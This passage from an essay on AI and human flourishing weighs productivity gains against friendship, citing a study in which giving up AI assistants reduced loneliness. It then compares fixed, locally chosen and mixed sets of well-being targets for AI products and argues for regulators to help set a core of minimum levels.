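If the company stopped after the first question, it might save each user two hours a week and declare success, but the users' employers could then fill those hours with more work. Something like this already happens. In Anthropic's interviews, 18 per cent of people worried that AI's productivity gains were illusory. A French freelancer described having to run faster and faster to stay in the same place.

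A company that stops after the second question could make a worse mistake. If it learns that 90 per cent of its users value friendship, it might design the assistant to be their friend, but people can value something very highly and not want AI to provide it. In the Public Record, reducing loneliness was among the least popular hopes for AI, though Americans presumably do care about being lonely.

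The two targets can also conflict. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most of them (84.4 per cent) used AI most often for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they had started using AI again. Some participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. An assistant can therefore save a user ten minutes by replacing a conversation with a colleague, and neither person may notice the loss.

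The experiment lasted only a few weeks, and people may enjoy a break from a technology they would miss after a year. Still, random assignment makes it better evidence of cause than a survey that compares heavy and light users.

The company could try to improve users' free time and protect their friendships. It would aim for more free hours, offer help with meeting friends to the 150 who want it, and check that users as a whole do not become more isolated. Protecting what people value resembles London and Heidari's second condition. The company would use ratings of importance to choose what to protect, and open answers with follow-ups to choose what to improve. This approach is an inference from the South African and Florence surveys, where people approved of almost every item they saw. Such ratings are poor at setting priorities but may be good enough for listing things not to damage.

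The measure of friendship should also record opportunity, so the company could ask users whether they have people they could see if they wanted to. If it counted meetings instead, it would treat a contented recluse as a failure and might start sending her reminders to go out.

### Fixed targets, local targets and a mixture

Some writers would use the same targets everywhere. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) treats Nussbaum's ten capabilities as a minimum that others may add to but not remove from. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes judging AI's success in six areas of people's lives: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security.

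Fixed targets let regulators compare products and track the same product for years. They also stop a company from dropping a target as soon as the results look bad, and they can cover people whom nobody consulted. Without them, developers may concentrate on a few subjects. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a project to build tests of AI's effects on people, reports that most existing efforts focus on users' mental and emotional well-being. A company could meet every target of that kind and still leave its users poorer or less able to take part in politics.

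Robeyns's objection about legitimacy applies to any fixed list, however good its items are. Some items are also unsuitable as targets for AI companies. Character may well be part of a flourishing life, but it would be intrusive for a company to grade its customers' characters. Nussbaum leaves virtue off her list to avoid a similar intrusion by governments. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that systems meant to encourage flourishing may push people towards hidden values. It recommends support for flourishing that is "user-authored", so that people remain in charge of their own lives.

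Locally set targets follow this advice more closely, and Anthropic's interviews show why they might differ. Learning was the main wish of 14 per cent of respondents in Central Asia, compared with 8 per cent worldwide, while help with managing daily life was especially popular in North America. A community may also be an occupation, and tradespeople and teachers could reasonably want different things from the same model. Among tradespeople, 45 per cent said that AI had already helped them learn. Only 4 per cent of them had seen it weaken people's thinking, compared with 24 per cent of teachers.

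However, local choices can neglect outsiders. If landlords set the targets for software that screens tenants, they will probably choose speed and fewer missed rent payments, and rejected applicants will have no say. Users may also get used to what a product offers and stop wanting what it replaced. And a company that consults many groups can publicise whichever targets it was going to meet anyway.

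A mixture would keep a small core and let the people affected add priorities. London and Heidari's model has this structure, with minimum levels for everybody and improvements that depend on each person's plans. For a school tutoring assistant, the core could require that pupils can still read, calculate and judge an argument without it, and that it does not make them less safe. Pupils, parents and teachers could then decide whether the assistant should concentrate on examinations, on pupils who have missed lessons, or on explanations in pupils' home languages. As in Alkire's proposal for measuring chronic poverty, researchers would repeat the consultation but keep measuring the core.

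This arrangement seems the most defensible, but the case for it is largely inferred. London and Heidari provide the two levels, and Burchardt and Vizard's experience in Britain suggests that public consultation can add to a fixed core. Neither shows that it would work for a product that millions of people use and that changes every few months. Repeated surveys would have to be fast enough to affect the next version.

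The mixture also leaves open who sets the core. Development fieldwork gives a reason to include the abilities people need to revise the other targets, such as thinking for themselves, getting reliable information and objecting without fear. A developer has an interest in setting the minimum levels for these abilities low, because people can more easily abandon an assistant they can do without. In the Public Record, 71 per cent of Americans wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Regulators could set these levels with independent experts and the people affected, and require developers to publish their results even when they miss a target.
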